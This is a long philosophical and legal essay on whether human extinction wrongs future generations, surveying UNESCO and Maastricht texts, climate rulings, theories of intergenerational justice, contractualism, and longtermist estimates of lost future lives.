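Under Article 3 of UNESCO's 1997 Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations, present generations should strive to ensure the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with due respect for human dignity. The 2024 Declaration has no equivalent article. Because Article 3 covers the continuation of humankind, it would apply to an extinction in 2040 even though nobody would be born afterwards to count as a victim. Of the texts that governments have adopted on future generations, it comes closest to recognising the loss of later generations as something to prevent in itself.

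Article 3 also prohibits undermining the "nature and form" of human life, so replacing *Homo sapiens* with digital minds would not count as perpetuating humankind in UNESCO's sense.

The article is harder to apply if everybody freely decides not to have children. Striving to perpetuate humankind would seem to require some effort to change their minds, but the reference to dignity presumably rules out forcing them. UNESCO's member states did not say how much effort short of force is required, and a duty to "strive" can be satisfied by an effort that fails.

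### The argument that future people have human rights

Experts, not governments, wrote the boldest legal text on future generations, the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023). Seven drafters led by the South African law professor Sandra Liebenberg produced it after almost six years of research and consultation. The signatories include current and former members of UN human rights bodies. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* identifies the text's most important contribution as recognizing future generations as holders of human rights, and contrasts this with the UN's references to "interests".

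The drafters and a later colleague explain the legal basis in Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025), *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Human rights treaties protect "all members of the human family" and set no limit in time.
2. It does not matter that nobody can identify future people individually. We can still refer to a group of them, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180.
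3. If we can reasonably foresee that these people will be denied fundamental rights unless we refrain from doing something, we owe them a duty to refrain.

The third step is the most persuasive. If a company buries leaking drums of poison that will reach a village's well in 60 years, it seems irrelevant that the children who will drink from it are not yet born. The example supports a duty today to avoid violating rights that people will have when they are alive, but not the Principles' claim that they have those rights already. This difference matters in practice because a person who already holds a right could have a representative in court now.

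The first step is open to dispute. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to ensure the rights of individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and people who do not exist are not obviously within any state's territory. Basson and colleagues also cite the drafting history of the Universal Declaration, in which a committee hoped to ensure that future generations would enjoy human rights. The committee may only have wanted the rights to remain in force when those generations were born.

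For further support, Basson and colleagues point out that most states have constitutions or statutes that refer to future generations, and they treat General Assembly resolutions as evidence of how governments understand human rights treaties. Since 2024, such resolutions have provided evidence on both sides. While negotiating the Declaration, governments removed rights for future generations from a draft. This does not prove that they denied such rights exist, but it makes it harder to claim that they accept them.

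The Principles are "non-binding but expert-drawn", as *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* describes them. They have roughly the same weight as the writings of leading experts, which international judges may use to help determine what the law is. The Commentary fills more than 250 pages of the *Human Rights Quarterly*, but most of its authors are explaining Principles they helped write.

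The Principles contain both existing law and proposals, because the drafters set out both to clarify the law and to develop it. Principle 9, for example, places the burden of proof "in all circumstances" on whoever wants to do something risky, and makes the burden heavier as the threat becomes larger and harder to reverse. Basson and colleagues call a reversed burden of proof an established part of precaution, but the International Court of Justice declined to apply one in the 2010 river case, so on this point at least the Principles go beyond existing law.

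Legal academics may be more sympathetic than governments. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 of them for *Protecting Future Generations* (2021). The respondents favoured considerably more legal protection for future people than they thought the law provides. Both researchers were working at the time with the Legal Priorities Project, a research group with longtermist aims. A lawyer can support protecting future people without accepting that those people hold rights, or that anyone has to bring them into existence.

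### Whether later generations must exist

Several of the Principles apply directly to possible causes of extinction. A state violates future generations' rights if it develops or uses nuclear or biological weapons, or AI systems that threaten the full enjoyment of those rights. It also violates them if it fails to protect future generations from biological threats, or to regulate research that poses a "reasonably foreseeable and substantial risk" to their rights.

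Principle 1 bears on whom human extinction would wrong, because it defines future generations as those who "do not yet exist but will exist". Principle 4 adds that nothing in the document gives an embryo or fetus a right to be born, or obliges anyone to give birth. The drafters included this mainly to prevent governments from using future generations as a reason to restrict abortion and contraception. Basson and colleagues go further in their explanation, writing that international law gives no future person a right to be born, and that human rights belong to people who will exist, "not those that necessarily ought to exist".

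If humanity went extinct in 2040, the Maastricht Principles, the most generous legal text on the subject, would not cover the people who would otherwise have been born after that date. Those people would never exist, and preventing their existence would not violate their rights. Ordinary human rights law already recognises a child born in 2035 as a victim, and the Principles add only that a lawyer could invoke that child's rights before the birth.

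A lawyer who simply counted violations of the Principles could judge a catastrophe with survivors to be worse than extinction. Suppose the virus spares 80 million people, and their descendants live for centuries in hunger and disease because of what the government did. Under the Principles, the government has violated the rights of every one of those descendants. If the virus kills the last 80 million too, the violations end with their deaths. The drafters surely did not intend this ranking, and a lawyer can avoid it by refusing to add violations together. But the Principles themselves give no reason to think that extinction is worse because later generations will never be born.

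In practice the gap may matter less, because officials deciding whether to inspect a laboratory don't know which of these disasters the laboratory might cause. Principle 9 requires strong precaution against irreparable harm to "the Earth's ability to sustain human life". A government that took enough care to protect future survivors from ruin would also reduce the risk of human extinction.

Basson and colleagues cite the Genocide Convention as one case in which the law does protect a group's continuation. The Convention prohibits measures intended to prevent births within a protected group as part of an attempt to destroy that group. They describe this protection as a collective right of the group and deny that it extends to the individuals who might have been born. The Convention does not cover humanity as a whole, but it is a precedent for protecting a people's future without giving rights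 to the unborn.

Surya Deva, the UN's special rapporteur on the right to development, thinks "future generations" should include plants, animals and fungi as well as humans. This definition has the odd result that future generations would still exist, and some might do well, after humans went extinct.

### How courts treat the unborn

Courts have considered future generations mostly in environmental cases, and some have spoken of rights. In 2018, Colombia's Supreme Court ruled for 25 young people who had asked it to stop the deforestation of the Amazon. By Cegonho's account, it held that humans of every generation are entitled to environmental rights. In 1996, Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote that the International Court of Justice must give "due recognition to the rights of future generations", but he was dissenting from the Court's opinion on nuclear weapons, and the majority did not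 adopt the idea.

More often, judges use future generations as a reason to read duties to living people broadly. The German Federal Constitutional Court did so on 24 March 2021, when young people and others challenged the country's climate law. The law specified emission cuts only until 2030, and allowed such high emissions before then that later cuts might have had to be drastic. The Court held that this endangered the complainants' own future freedom, and ordered the legislature to plan further ahead. The state has a duty concerning future generations, but the judges stated that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights under the German constitution and that the complainants were relying on their own rights. Some accounts of the case are less careful. Cegonho credits it with establishing an intergenerational duty to protect, and Basson and colleagues cite it as an example of young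 people suing for themselves and for future generations.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar position in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*, decided on 9 April 2024. Four older women and an association with over 2,500 members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming. The Court rejected the individual women's standing but accepted the association's, and found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. The judges acknowledged that future generations will probably bear an increasingly severe burden and have no say in today's decisions, but said that states' obligations under the European Convention are to people currently alive. *Back to the Future?* describes this approach as based on duties, not on future generations' rights.

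The Court did not decide whether Switzerland had violated the right to life, but explained how that right could apply to climate change. An applicant would have to show a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life", with some closeness in time between the threat and the harm. Wadud (2024), who teaches human rights law at the University of Dhaka, welcomes this as more generous than the UN Human Rights Committee's approach. Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented, thought the effects of climate change too remote for the right to life to apply. Even the majority's test would not help the unborn, because it requires a threat to the applicant.

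In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change, and what legal consequences follow when it harms "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations". The question invited the Court to treat future generations as injured parties. In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the Court instead used fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' existing obligations, and did not declare that unborn people hold rights. The judges also called climate change an "existential problem of planetary proportions", which is stronger language than anything in the 2024 Declaration. They meant a danger to all forms of life, and made no finding about whether humanity might die out.

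The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in an advisory opinion on the climate emergency published the same month. It recognised a right to a healthy climate, which protects a collective interest that present and future generations share with other species. A narrow majority also held that states may never permit conduct that irreversibly damages the ecosystems on which life depends. The majority gave this prohibition the highest status in international law, alongside the bans on genocide and slavery, so no treaty can override it.

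A prohibition of this kind does not depend on identifying a present or future victim, which makes it the closest an international court has come to protecting the conditions for humanity's survival. Yet it does not protect survival itself. The virus of 2040 would infect people but leave the forests, oceans and climate unharmed, so a state that let it escape could make humanity extinct without doing the kind of damage that the Court had in mind.

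## Theories of justice between generations

The 2024 Declaration and the Maastricht Principles protect people who will exist, but not those who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Similarly, most philosophers who write about justice between generations ask how one generation should divide resources, opportunities and risks between itself and later generations, and they usually assume that later generations will exist.

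Theories of justice normally deal with people who live at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes how our relations with future people differ. We cannot cooperate or trade with people who will be born in 2200. We can make their lives worse, but they cannot affect ours. Our decisions also affect who will exist, how many people there will be, and whether there will be any at all. The leading theories deal fairly well with the lack of cooperation and the unequal power, but less well with our ability to decide whether later people exist.

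### Rawls's just savings principle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls gave the first systematic account of what we owe future people. He imagines people choosing principles for their society from an "original position", in which they do not know their wealth, talents, social class or which generation they belong to. They have to choose how much every generation should save, where saving includes passing on knowledge and working institutions as well as money and machines.

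The parties in Rawls's original position have no obvious reason to agree to save anything for later generations. They all belong to the same generation, and whatever they decide, their predecessors have already saved for them or not. In 1971 Rawls dealt with this by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. By 1993 he had withdrawn that assumption and instead asked them to choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

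Under the resulting "just savings principle", while a society is too poor or unstable to support just institutions, each generation must save enough to help later ones establish them. Once those institutions are secure, the duty to add to savings ends, but each generation must maintain the institutions and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, leave its descendants at least the equivalent of what it received.

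Rawls hardly considers extinction, because in most of his discussion he assumes that the number of future people is constant. His method doesn't determine whether a generation may end humanity either. Suppose the people in the original position consider a principle that lets any generation bring humanity to a painless end. They already know that they exist, so no earlier generation can have used this permission and prevented their birth, and they lose nothing by allowing it.

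The original position could instead include every possible person, even those who will be born only if humanity continues. They would have a powerful motive to forbid extinction, but the same motive would lead them to forbid contraception. It is also hard to make sense of a choice by a person who may never exist. In her 2015 Oxford thesis, *What we owe to future people*, the political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns found no plausible version of Rawls's original position that could accommodate future people.

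### One hundred units each

The difficulty is easiest to see in a simple version of Rawls's "at least the equivalent" requirement, on which each generation must leave every successor at least as much as its own members had. Suppose that people now alive have 100 units each of whatever justice should distribute, and can choose among three futures:

1. A billion successors, with 100 units each.
2. A billion successors, with 90 units each.
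3. No successors.

The second future breaks the rule a billion times, but the third never breaks it, because it has no successors who could receive less than 100 units.

Few people would rank the futures this way. A life with 90 units may be very good, and it seems perverse to treat a slightly poorer world as an injustice and an empty one as acceptable. The result is even stranger if the present generation has already used up so much that 90 units is the most it can leave, because it can then comply only by making sure that no one comes after it.

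Measuring the total inheritance instead of each person's share doesn't help. The virus of 2040 would kill everyone but leave the farmland, libraries and power stations intact. A generation required to pass on an undiminished stock of wealth would have met that requirement, even though nobody would be alive to inherit it.

A duty that applies only if certain people exist is logically coherent. Parents must feed any children they have, but this doesn't oblige anyone to have children. *Should there be future people?* (Sanklecha 2017) makes the same point about climate change, which many people describe as an injustice to future generations. That description depends on assumptions about whether future people will exist, who they will be and how many there will be.

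Giving possible people a right to be born would remove the condition, but it would also mean that a couple who decided against having a child wronged the child they might have had. Very few people believe that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that people have no obligation to have children for the sake of those possible children. Anyone who accepts this needs some other objection to the third future.

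### Reciprocity and equality

One possible basis for duties to future generations is reciprocity. We have received language, medicine and roads from people we can never repay, so perhaps we owe something comparable to the people who come after us. Philosophers call this indirect reciprocity, because those who receive a benefit pass one on to someone other than the original giver. It is one of five kinds of theory compared by the philosopher Axel Gosseries (2008), who asks whether each prohibits, permits or requires a generation to save (leave more than it received) or "dissave" (leave less). Under indirect reciprocity, a generation may save but may not dissave.

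If we owe it to our successors to pass on what our predecessors gave us, that debt lapses when there are no successors. We might instead owe it to our predecessors, but a duty to the dead needs a separate defence.

Direct reciprocity is possible between generations whose lives overlap. For example, working adults may support the old, expecting younger people to support them later. If a government's carelessness made everyone infertile, the last people born would pay for their elders' care and then grow old with no younger people to look after them. This would clearly be unjust to them. The injustice would be less clear if they had freely chosen not to have children, since they would have brought the problem on themselves.

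Gosseries favours an egalitarian theory, which is stricter than indirect reciprocity in one respect. Once a society has finished accumulating, a generation should normally leave neither more nor less than it received. If people inherit 100 units each and leave 110 each, the extra 10 could have gone to the worst off among them. Rawls's principle does not forbid leaving more.

Neither kind of equality rules out extinction. If there are no future people, none of them can have an unequal share, and a generation that expected no successors could spend its whole inheritance on its own poor without leaving anyone less than they were due. In *What is Intergenerational Justice?*, Gosseries (2023) asks whether people alive now can have duties to the unborn and, if so, what and how much they owe them. The book's chapters concern how we should treat our successors, and a separate argument would have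 to establish that we should have any.

### Giving everyone enough

The Graz philosopher Lukas Meyer has defended a less demanding standard. In *Enough for the Future*, Meyer and Roser (2009) argue for understanding what we owe future people in terms of their welfare rights and claims to a share of resources. On a sufficiency standard, everyone has a strong claim to enough, whenever they live. Once people have enough, the reasons to give them more weaken or, on some versions, disappear.

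A theory that requires the present generation to leave future generations enough has to define "enough". *Basic Needs and Sufficiency* requires the present generation to enable future generations to meet their basic needs, such as drinkable water, food and health care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading Rawls as also setting a threshold, at the conditions people need to establish and preserve just institutions.

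A sufficiency standard avoids some problems with the alternatives. Valuing equality between generations in itself implies that it is in one respect bad if future people become better off than we are. Giving priority to benefits for the worst off can be extremely demanding, because small benefits to a vast number of future people might outweigh large sacrifices today. Under a sufficiency standard, a generation that leaves its successors 90 units when 60 is enough has done nothing wrong.

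This corrects what the theory implies about the second future but not the third, because if there are no successors, nobody has less than 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is sympathetic to sufficiency but acknowledges that such a theory may give no reason to prefer a future in which everyone lives far above the threshold to one with no people.

Some versions of the theory may even favour extinction. Suppose the next generation would have eight billion members, of whom one billion would fall below the threshold whatever we did. A rule of minimising deprivation would favour having no next generation, since this would avoid a billion deprived lives. A rule of maximising the number of people with enough would favour continuing, because seven billion would have enough, but it would also favour adding more people with enough, without any obvious limit. Philosophers proposed rules of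 this kind for sharing out resources when not everyone can have enough. These rules are much less plausible for deciding how many people there should be.

Some defenders of sufficiency therefore appeal to more than rights. They argue that we owe respect to what our predecessors left us and to the long-term projects of people now alive, so we should not wilfully destroy what those projects depend on. On this view, causing extinction could be wrong, but we would not owe the duty to future people, although they would benefit from it.

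### Can justice require successors?

The most practical reply to the no-successors example is that generations overlap. The last people alive would include children, unless humanity had stopped having them decades earlier. If 100 units corresponds to a life of 80 years, a child born in 2035 who died in the 2040 outbreak would have received about 6 units, while many of the people who licensed the laboratory would have received nearly all of theirs. Every theory described so far can treat this as unjust.

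Overlap between generations can also extend duties further into the future. We owe the children we live with a fair share, which includes the means to meet their duties to their own children, who will need the means to provide for theirs. This argument doesn't require anyone to owe anything to strangers born centuries later, but it does depend on each generation having children. If today's children will have none, their fair share doesn't need to include the means to provide for the next generation.

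The overlap reply therefore works against sudden extinction but is much weaker against gradual extinction. If everyone freely stopped having children, each living person could still receive a full 100 units. Even in the virus case, the reply rests only on the complaint of the children who die, which would be just as strong if a few million adults survived on a remote island and repopulated the Earth.

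Rawls's theory suggests a different reply, because it requires each generation to maintain "the conditions needed to establish and to preserve a just basic structure over time". The basic structure is a society's main political and economic institutions, such as courts and parliaments. These can't function without people, so a generation that let humanity die out would not have preserved them. If Rawls meant that just institutions must continue, his principle forbids even a painless, voluntary extinction.

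A more natural reading is that we should preserve just institutions for whoever will live under them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the duty as doing what is necessary to let future people go on living under just institutions. On this reading, the duty again depends on there being future people. The more ambitious reading, that we must ensure there are people to keep just institutions going, also has odd consequences. It would give us a reason to prevent the extinction of a just society that didn't apply to a tyranny with no hope of reform, and a very small population with just institutions would satisfy it. Rawls's duty supports the overlap reply, since living children need working institutions, but it is a weak basis for a duty to have successors.

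The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas started from such a duty instead of deriving it from a theory of fair shares. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology had extended the reach of human action beyond anything earlier ethicists had needed to consider. His first imperative is that there should be a humanity. He held that people should act only in ways compatible with the continuation of genuinely human life.

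Jonas agreed that someone who does not exist has no claims and cannot suffer a violation of rights. He therefore based the duty to continue humanity on the value of there being creatures capable of responsibility, not on a duty to the individuals who would be born. He distinguished it from any duty of a particular person to go on living or have children. In his view, an individual may perhaps choose death, but humanity as a whole may not, and no statesman may gamble with humanity's existence, however attractive the prize. When predictions conflict, he recommended giving more weight to the bad ones, an approach he called the "heuristics of fear".

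Jonas's reply is the only one of the three that clearly rules out the third future, including the version in which everyone freely decides not to have children. UNESCO's 1997 commitment to the perpetuation of humankind is similar in spirit. But Jonas succeeds by leaving the justice view. He would call an extinction that everybody wanted wrong, even though nobody would have received an unfair share. Someone who doubts that the existence of responsible creatures is valuable in itself will find little reason in ideas of fairness to think otherwise. Jonas also has to explain what should happen if too few people want children, since a collective duty is empty if it never requires anything of anyone.

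### Finneron-Burns's contractualism

Finneron-Burns accepts that justice gives us no reason to create successors for their own sake, and asks what other reasons there are against extinction. She uses a contractualist test from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which a principle fails if anyone could reasonably reject it. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, describe two restrictions that Scanlon places on reasons for rejecting a principle. The reasons must belong to individuals, so people cannot combine their complaints. They must also concern how the principle affects those individuals, so nobody can reject it merely because it would make the universe worse.

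These restrictions explain why Finneron-Burns, in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017), accepts only two of the four candidate reasons for thinking extinction wrong.

She excludes the births that extinction would prevent, because wronging someone means failing to take their interests into account. A person we never create bears no burden from the principle that allowed us not to create them. Existence is also not an interest, in her view, because a person has to exist before they can have interests.

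The loss of rational life and civilisation also fails the contractualist test, because a loss counts only if it is a burden for someone. If a living musician grieves that no one will ever play Bach again, that grief counts. But the loss of the music itself, once no one is left, is impersonal, and Scanlon's restrictions exclude it.

That leaves the pain, death and psychological trauma that living people would suffer. The trauma might go well beyond fear. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that many things we value, such as medical research or political reform, would lose much of their point if we knew that no one would live after us.

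On this account, how humanity ends matters a great deal. Releasing the 2040 virus would be a terrible wrong, because it would take decades of life from people who had every reason to object. An unforeseen asteroid would kill as many people, but nobody would have acted wrongly. If everyone happily agreed not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, no one would have a complaint.

Because Scanlon bans adding up complaints, a woman of thirty killed by the virus has no stronger objection as one of eight billion victims than as one of eight. Contractualists can still let numbers decide between equally strong claims, so they need not be indifferent to the death toll. But the theory treats extinction as the same kind of wrong as other mass killing, on the largest possible scale.

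In *What we owe to future people*, Finneron-Burns (2024) uses the contractualist method to ask how good a life we must leave future people, when individuals may have children, and what difference uncertainty makes. Finneron-Burns also asks whether we should try to ensure that as many people as possible live in the future or allow humans to become extinct. It is sensible to treat this question separately from the quality of future lives, because the 100-unit example shows that an answer to one may imply nothing about the other.

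Beard and Kaczmarek, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, broadly agree with Finneron-Burns's reasons for thinking extinction wrong, but deny that contractualism excludes the unborn. They argue that she considers only people's interest in avoiding burdens and overlooks their interest in receiving benefits. Following Parfit's last paper, they hold that being born into a good life is good for a person, even if it is not *better* for them than never existing, because someone who never exists cannot be worse off. In their view, a person who would have been glad to be alive gives us a reason to reject a principle that permits extinction, and that reason comes from the future in which the person exists.

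Finneron-Burns's opponents can appeal to the case of a miserable life. Most people think that if a child's life would be worse than nothing, the child's suffering is a reason not to have them. It seems arbitrary to let a possible person's suffering count against creating them but never let their happiness count in favour. Finneron-Burns could reply that a miserable child who is created will have a complaint, while a happy child who is never created will have none. Philosophers have long disputed whether this difference justifies treating the two cases differently, and neither side can settle the question by appealing to contractualism alone.

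Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, their view may give possible people less weight than they need it to. They reject the idea that never being born is as serious a burden as being forced to live a neutral life, because almost everything we do affects who is born and so would wrong somebody. To avoid the same problem, they hold that a claim to be born need not be equivalent to an existing person's claim to a benefit. But if each claim to be born is weak, and contractualists can't add claims together, then trillions of possible people may still lose to one living person with a serious objection. The unborn would count for something in this theory but would not dominate it, as they may in a theory that adds up well-being.

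### Extinction risk as an unfair imposition

The justice view supports a stronger objection to the risk of extinction than to the absence of later generations, because real people bear the risk.

Suppose the laboratory in the 2040 example has 1,000 investors, who each gain a million dollars a year, and its work carries a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year. If the investors divided their billion dollars equally among everyone they endangered, each person would receive 12.5 cents a year. Nearly all of these people receive nothing, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

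People put at risk by a laboratory's work on a virus have a complaint even if the virus never escapes, because a few people take the gains from the work while everyone is exposed to the danger. Driving also puts other people at risk, but most of those people benefit from roads, cars and deliveries. The laboratory's risk would be easier to justify if its work produced vaccines for everybody and the people exposed had some say in its safety rules.

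Future generations can also have a complaint of this kind. If the laboratory keeps operating and humanity survives until 2100, people born that year will live under a danger that others created for profit long before. Because these people will exist, the no-successors problem does not arise. Catriona McKinnon, the political theorist who proposed the crime of postericide, makes a related argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that creating or accelerating a mechanism of extinction undermines people's security and threatens the goods they need for lives of value, even if extinction never happens.

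Fairness gives us a reason to stop a few people gambling with everyone's lives, but it doesn't explain why the deaths of the last survivors would matter more than other deaths. If everyone shared the laboratory's profits equally and freely agreed to the gamble, the complaint of unfairness would disappear, but the chance of extinction would be the same. The complaint would also be almost as strong against a virus that could kill 99% of people as against one that could kill everyone.

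Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, argues that researchers on global catastrophe have paid too little attention to who causes a risk, who bears it and who pays to reduce it. The title refers to the field's traditional focus on individuals or small groups who might cause a disaster by accident or on purpose, such as a careless virologist or a doomsday cult. Jones does not dismiss these dangers but points out that economic and political systems shape such people's incentives. If a laboratory technician drops a flask, for example, this means also examining the investors who resisted inspection and the government that gave in to them.

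Jones's main evidence comes from climate change. The richest 10% of the world's people were responsible for 52% of cumulative carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the poorest half for 7%. The countries most exposed to the effects of climate change tend to be poorer ones that contributed least. Jones criticises researchers who describe climate change as the sum of small choices by everyone, because this hides large differences in responsibility.

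The comparison between climate change and extinction is imperfect. Rich people can buy protection from floods and heat, so climate change harms people very unequally, whereas extinction would kill everyone. The inequality would then lie mainly in who had profited from the risk, who had a say in it and who had enjoyed a full life before the end. For many disasters, however, nobody can know beforehand whether anyone will survive, and if some people do, their survival may depend on wealth and location.

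Measures to prevent a catastrophe can also be unfair. Jones cites hydroelectric dams that forced marginalised communities from their homes, and ethanol production that diverted crops into fuel and raised food prices for the poor. The astronomer Martin Rees has discussed an oppressive police state as a possible safeguard against dangerous technologies, though he calls it deeply unpalatable. Everyone would share the protection, but some groups would probably suffer much more than others from the policing.

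Jones also thinks that fairness makes prevention more likely to succeed. In climate negotiations, rich countries, especially the United States, pressed for cuts by everyone without offering poorer countries financial or technical help. Poorer countries refused, and Jones traces 30 years of disagreement to this dispute. Other obstacles, including the political power of fossil fuel producers, make it hard to say how much a fairer offer would have sped up progress. Still, a treaty on dangerous research would need the cooperation of countries that had gained little from the research, and their governments would have good reason to ask who had created the danger and who would pay for the inspectors. Jones calls for research on these questions for nuclear weapons, biological risks, volcanoes and AI. For AI, this research could start from existing work on AI and inequality.

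## Longtermist accounting of lost future lives

Ideas of fairness give little reason to prefer a populated future to an empty one, because in an empty future nobody receives less than their due. But the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, implies that extinction is bad because of all the good lives it would prevent. Longtermists have tried to estimate the number of these lives.

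### The argument

The longtermist case for preventing extinction has four steps:

1. A person's well-being matters equally whenever that person lives.
2. A very large number of people may live in the future.
3. Their lives will be good on balance.
4. People alive now can change the probability that those future people exist.

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley) bases the first step of its argument on the claim that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) concludes that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, which it takes to begin about a century from now.

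Most people would agree that poisoning a child in 200 years is as bad as poisoning one tomorrow. The longtermist argument about extinction requires this impartiality, but it also requires that creating a happy person is as good as giving the same amount of happiness to someone who already exists. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom explicitly assumes that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whether or not the person exists yet. He also assumes that these values add up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.

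The first step also rules out the common practice in economics of giving benefits less weight merely because they come later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life today counts for as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. If the population stayed constant, the entire future would count for only as much as a hundred undiscounted years. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument fails at even a modest rate of this kind. They report that moral philosophers almost universally reject such discounting, as did 38% of the specialists in a recent survey of economists.

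The fourth step explains why longtermists focus on extinction. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, but extinction is permanent. If humanity survives, it may last for a very long time, so anything that makes survival more likely can have effects that don't fade.

### How many people there might be

Bostrom's most cautious estimate of future lives, published in 2013, includes only biological humans living on Earth. If the planet remains habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, at least 10¹⁶ people could still be born. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) puts the number of people who have lived so far at about 100 billion, so 10¹⁶ is 100,000 times as many.

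Greaves and MacAskill use a set of scenarios from Newberry's work, some of which include space settlement or conscious digital minds:

| Scenario | Duration | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion years | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
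| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

In the first scenario, humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. This scenario has ten times as many people per century as Bostrom's estimate but lasts a thousandth as long, so it includes a hundredth as many people overall.

Nobody knows which of these scenarios is most likely, but the expected number of future people depends mainly on the largest ones. A 50% chance that humanity dies out soon only halves that number. But if someone who expects ten billion people per century for a million years then gives a 1% chance to a trillion per century for 100 million years, their expected number rises a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. This figure depends on small probabilities of enormous populations, and some people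 refuse to base their decisions on those, so Greaves and MacAskill also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴.

The restricted estimate gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century.

Greaves and MacAskill count as human any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones, so nearly all the lives in the larger estimates could still be lived after *Homo sapiens* had died out. Only the estimates for biological people on Earth come close to the number of lives that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would prevent.

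### What one percentage point is worth

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Suppose a government can reduce the probability of extinction by one percentage point, for example from 3% to 2%. In expectation, this saves 0.01 × 8.2 billion, or 82 million, living people. If extinction would also prevent Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the same reduction saves a further 0.01 × 10¹⁶, or 100 trillion, lives in expectation, about 1.2 million for every living person saved. With the restricted estimate, it saves 10¹² future lives, still about 12,000 for every living person saved.

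Bostrom argues that lowering the risk by even one millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million future lives. This is more than a full percentage point is worth if only living people count. He proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule is for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and Bostrom accepts that there are other moral aims.

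To find out what this implies for spending, Greaves and MacAskill compare malaria bednets with several ways of reducing extinction risk. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. The table shows the expected number of lives that each $100 saves or adds.

| $100 spent on | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Main estimate (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
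| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the restricted estimate, only the AI spending does better than nets, and the figures for AI are the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective this work is. So the conclusion that money does more good against extinction than against malaria requires either an expected future population somewhat above 10¹⁴, at which the pandemic spending would do more good than nets, or a rough judgment about what AI safety research can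 achieve.

### How the result depends on the view

On the total view, the calculation needs no adjustment, provided that future lives are good on average. It counts present deaths and lost future lives in the same unit, lives, and the future lives are so much more numerous that the deaths of everyone now alive hardly affect the total.

On a **critical-level view**, an additional person improves an outcome only if their lifetime well-being exceeds a fixed level. People adopt this view to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Suppose the average future life contains 10 units of well-being and the critical level is 4. Each future life then adds 6 units, and the reduction of one percentage point is worth 60% as much as before, equivalent to 6 × 10¹³ lives.

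With a critical level of 10, equal to the welfare of the average future life, future lives add nothing. With a level of 12, each subtracts 2 units, and survival makes the world vastly worse. The value of saving people now alive does not change, because they exist in both outcomes and the critical level cancels out. A critical level therefore makes little practical difference unless it is close to or above the welfare of the average future life, in which case it can reverse the conclusion.

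In 1996, the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a variant that replaces the single level with a range. If the average future life falls within that range, the calculation may not rank a world with future people as better than, worse than or exactly as good as a world without them.

On a person-affecting view, only the 82 million count, and the 10¹⁴ future lives are excluded because nobody is worse off for never existing (a claim that philosophers dispute). Greaves and MacAskill concede that one may have to accept controversial views about population to conclude that preventing extinction does more good in the far future than the best alternatives do in the near future.

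One reply is that longtermists need not base their case on preventing extinction. An authoritarian government might use superintelligent AI to take over the world and make its ideology permanent. A large population would exist with or without the takeover, and preventing it would improve those people's lives. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, describes this as a way to defend longtermism without assuming that adding good lives is good in itself. The argument may well succeed as a defence of longtermism, but it gives no reason to think extinction is worse than the deaths of the people it kills.

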